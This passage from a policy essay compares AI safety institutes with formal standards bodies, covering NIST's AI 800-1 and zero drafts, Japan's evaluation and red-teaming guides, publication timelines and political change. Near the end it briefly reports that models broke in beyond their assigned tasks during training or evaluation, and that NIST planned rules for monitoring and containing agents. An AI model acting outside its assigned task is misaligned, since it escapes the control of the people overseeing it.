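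Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates flexible because the templates have to suit everything from language models to models trained on photographs of the sky. Still, one condition in the profile is poorly suited to advanced models. The draft recommends publishing a risk analysis if people have already documented harm and traced it to the model or similar ones. The first model to help a novice make a weapon might have no such harm on record, so the analysis would be optional when it mattered most. AI 800-1 avoids this by having the developer forecast misuse before the model exists.

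Amironesei and Dunietz let any interested party write a profile for a particular type of model or level of risk, and a profile may make an optional field mandatory. An institute could fix the problem fairly simply by writing one for dual-use foundation models that requires an account of misuse risk and the safeguards against it. This would bring some of the substance of AI 800-1 into a formal standard without SC 42 having to adopt the whole document.

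The draft also has an optional field where a company can list the frameworks and codes of conduct it has followed and any certificates it holds. If companies used this field, researchers could count claims to follow AI 800-1 and see which ones an outsider had certified. For now, they would have to search each company's publications and interpret phrases like "informed by".

Whole AI systems are outside the draft's scope. They were originally a possible part of it, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed limiting the work to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the narrower scope because it considers the documentation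 of whole systems less mature.

For the bank in the earlier example, the templates would cover the rented model but not the tools that let the assistant look up accounts and block cards, or the filters that the developer supplies with the model. A red team that got past one of those filters would have found a serious weakness in something the standard doesn't describe.

### Did the institutes' guidance feed either draft?

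The testing outline shows no such influence. NIST modelled the outline's structure on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and on a standard for software testing. The outline also refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it doesn't mention AI 800-1, either Japanese guide or the joint statement, although all four were available by then.

An institute's guide also couldn't have been one of the outline's formal references, the documents readers need in order to apply a standard, because NIST limited these to existing ISO documents. A standards committee could still borrow ideas or wording from AI 800-1, but it couldn't simply tell readers to follow Practice 4.2.

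NIST planned to leave out detailed test methods because they are changing too quickly to standardise. It concentrated on defining four words that people often use loosely:

- **Evaluation** is the broad term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria.
- **Testing** is one way to evaluate, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.
- **Verification** checks that a product meets its specifications.
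- **Validation** checks that it meets the needs of its intended use.

Under these definitions, the bank's testing firm tests two models when it gives them the same 200 questions. The bank validates its assistant when it finds out whether customers can use it to block a lost card. A good test score doesn't show that they can, and using separate words makes that harder to overlook. NIST also noted that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with its use in other fields. The American and Japanese definitions of the term differ in this way, so a formal standard could help settle the vocabulary even if it contained no test methods.

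The documentation draft's sources are harder to trace because its bibliography is still blank. It shares some subjects with AI 800-1, such as remaining risk and incident reports, but these are common in writing about AI risk, so the overlap doesn't prove copying.

AI 800-2 came out six months after the testing outline, so it couldn't have influenced that text. A full draft on testing would be the first real chance to check for any influence. For now, NIST has built a route to formal standards, but there is no sign that it has been used for any of the six documents.

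### Should institutes write standards?

The case for giving the institutes a larger role rests on their expertise and speed. Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes could help make progress on standards faster than traditional standards organisations while keeping quality high. CSIS also values having research, testing and guidance in one body. People who have worked out why a test failed are well placed to advise others on running it.

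CSIS also argues that shared definitions would let governments measure safety in the same way, though they could still set different thresholds according to their tolerance for risk. A company then wouldn't have to prove that its product was safe by a different measure for each government.

Its main precedent is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. Manufacturers take part willingly because safety helps them to sell cars. However, the stars work because buyers can see them. According to the US institute's slides, its agreements with leading developers provide for confidential sharing of test results. Confidentiality may well be necessary to get access to unreleased models, but customers can't reward a safer model if they never see its results.

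Neither group wanted institutes to replace formal standards bodies. Adan and colleagues say that the Network isn't one, and they expected its agreements to contribute to formal standards. They also wanted it to let others decide how much risk is acceptable, because that question is more about values than evidence. The two groups therefore disagree in practice about how much an institute should write before it hands the work over to a committee.

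The zero drafts are a compromise that at least some in industry like. In comments on the documentation outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's leadership in developing such "pre-standards" essential. It cited American leadership in AI as the reason, which may not persuade the other countries in SC 42.

The argument for formal bodies is that they offer due process, wider participation and stability. They do have an advantage on due process, since NIST could ignore comments on AI 800-1 without explanation.

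It is less clear which process allows wider participation. The people who complained to NIST said that formal standards work often lacks the range of expertise AI needs. Votes in that process are valuable, but national delegations hold them, and a small charity may struggle to send anyone to years of meetings. Commenting on a NIST draft takes one email. The zero drafts let people contribute easily at the start and leave formal voting for later, though people who can take part only at the start may have their suggestions dropped.

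### The record on speed

| Text | First public version | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | July 2024 | Second draft after six months; no final version found by November 2026 |
| Japan's evaluation guide | September 2024 | Major revisions in March 2025 and July 2026 |
| Japan's red-teaming guide | September 2024 | One revision, in March 2025 |
| Joint statement | November 2024 | No revision found |
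| AI 800-2 | January 2026 | No final version found by November 2026 |
| Network's best practice document | July 2026 | Published five months after the areas of consensus |
| Zero draft on documentation | Outline in September 2025 | Full draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began |

The institutes produce first versions quickly, but the American one has been much worse at finishing them. Japan's institute avoided that problem by issuing its guides as finished versions and revising them later, which gave companies a settled text to use in the meantime.

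A zero draft still has to go through the slow part of the formal process. If NIST submitted the documentation draft at the end of 2026 and SC 42 took the usual three years, the standard would appear at the end of 2029, almost five years after the project began. A thorough first draft might save a year. Japan's institute, by contrast, found in less than two years that its evaluation guide had to cover AI agents.

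The institutes' speed is most useful after something goes wrong. In November 2026, four months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their models, MeriTalk reported that NIST was planning voluntary principles for such cases, covering highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation. NIST also planned a group on monitoring and containing agents. A formal committee would probably still have been discussing whether to start a project. But NIST had only announced a plan, and its record on finishing drafts makes the result uncertain.

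This record supports dividing the work much as NIST proposed for testing. Formal standards can set out definitions, records and duties that should last for years, while institutes publish detailed methods and update them often. This arrangement would work badly if the institutes left their methods in draft.

### When the government changes

American companies saw the risk of relying on an institute that could change with the administration. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed a letter asking Congress to establish the US institute in law, according to CSIS. Three months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to AI 800-1, and the institute has since changed its name twice.

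The AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised framework as future work. Both AI 800-1 and Japan's evaluation guide drew on the framework, and one of the Japanese guide's evaluation perspectives covers misinformation. Japan can keep its own text, but an American political decision would make the two countries' documents match less closely.

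NIST's new taxonomy of attacks even changes basic vocabulary, referring to "SI systems" after the administration's term "super intelligence". NIST says the taxonomy should give other standards a common language, but a standards committee in another country is unlikely to adopt "SI" and would have to replace the term before using the document.

Guidance from an institute isn't always this fragile. Japan has changed prime minister at least twice since its evaluation guide came out, and its institute kept revising the guide. That was an easier test, because the new leaders came from the same party and had no reason to undo their predecessors' AI policy.

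Politics also affects formal standards bodies. In its March slides, NIST tied the zero drafts to a part of the Action Plan about using the American position in standards bodies to promote the administration's approach to AI. But the United States would need other countries' votes to do this in SC 42. A government also can't withdraw an ISO standard alone, as it can its own institute's guidance.
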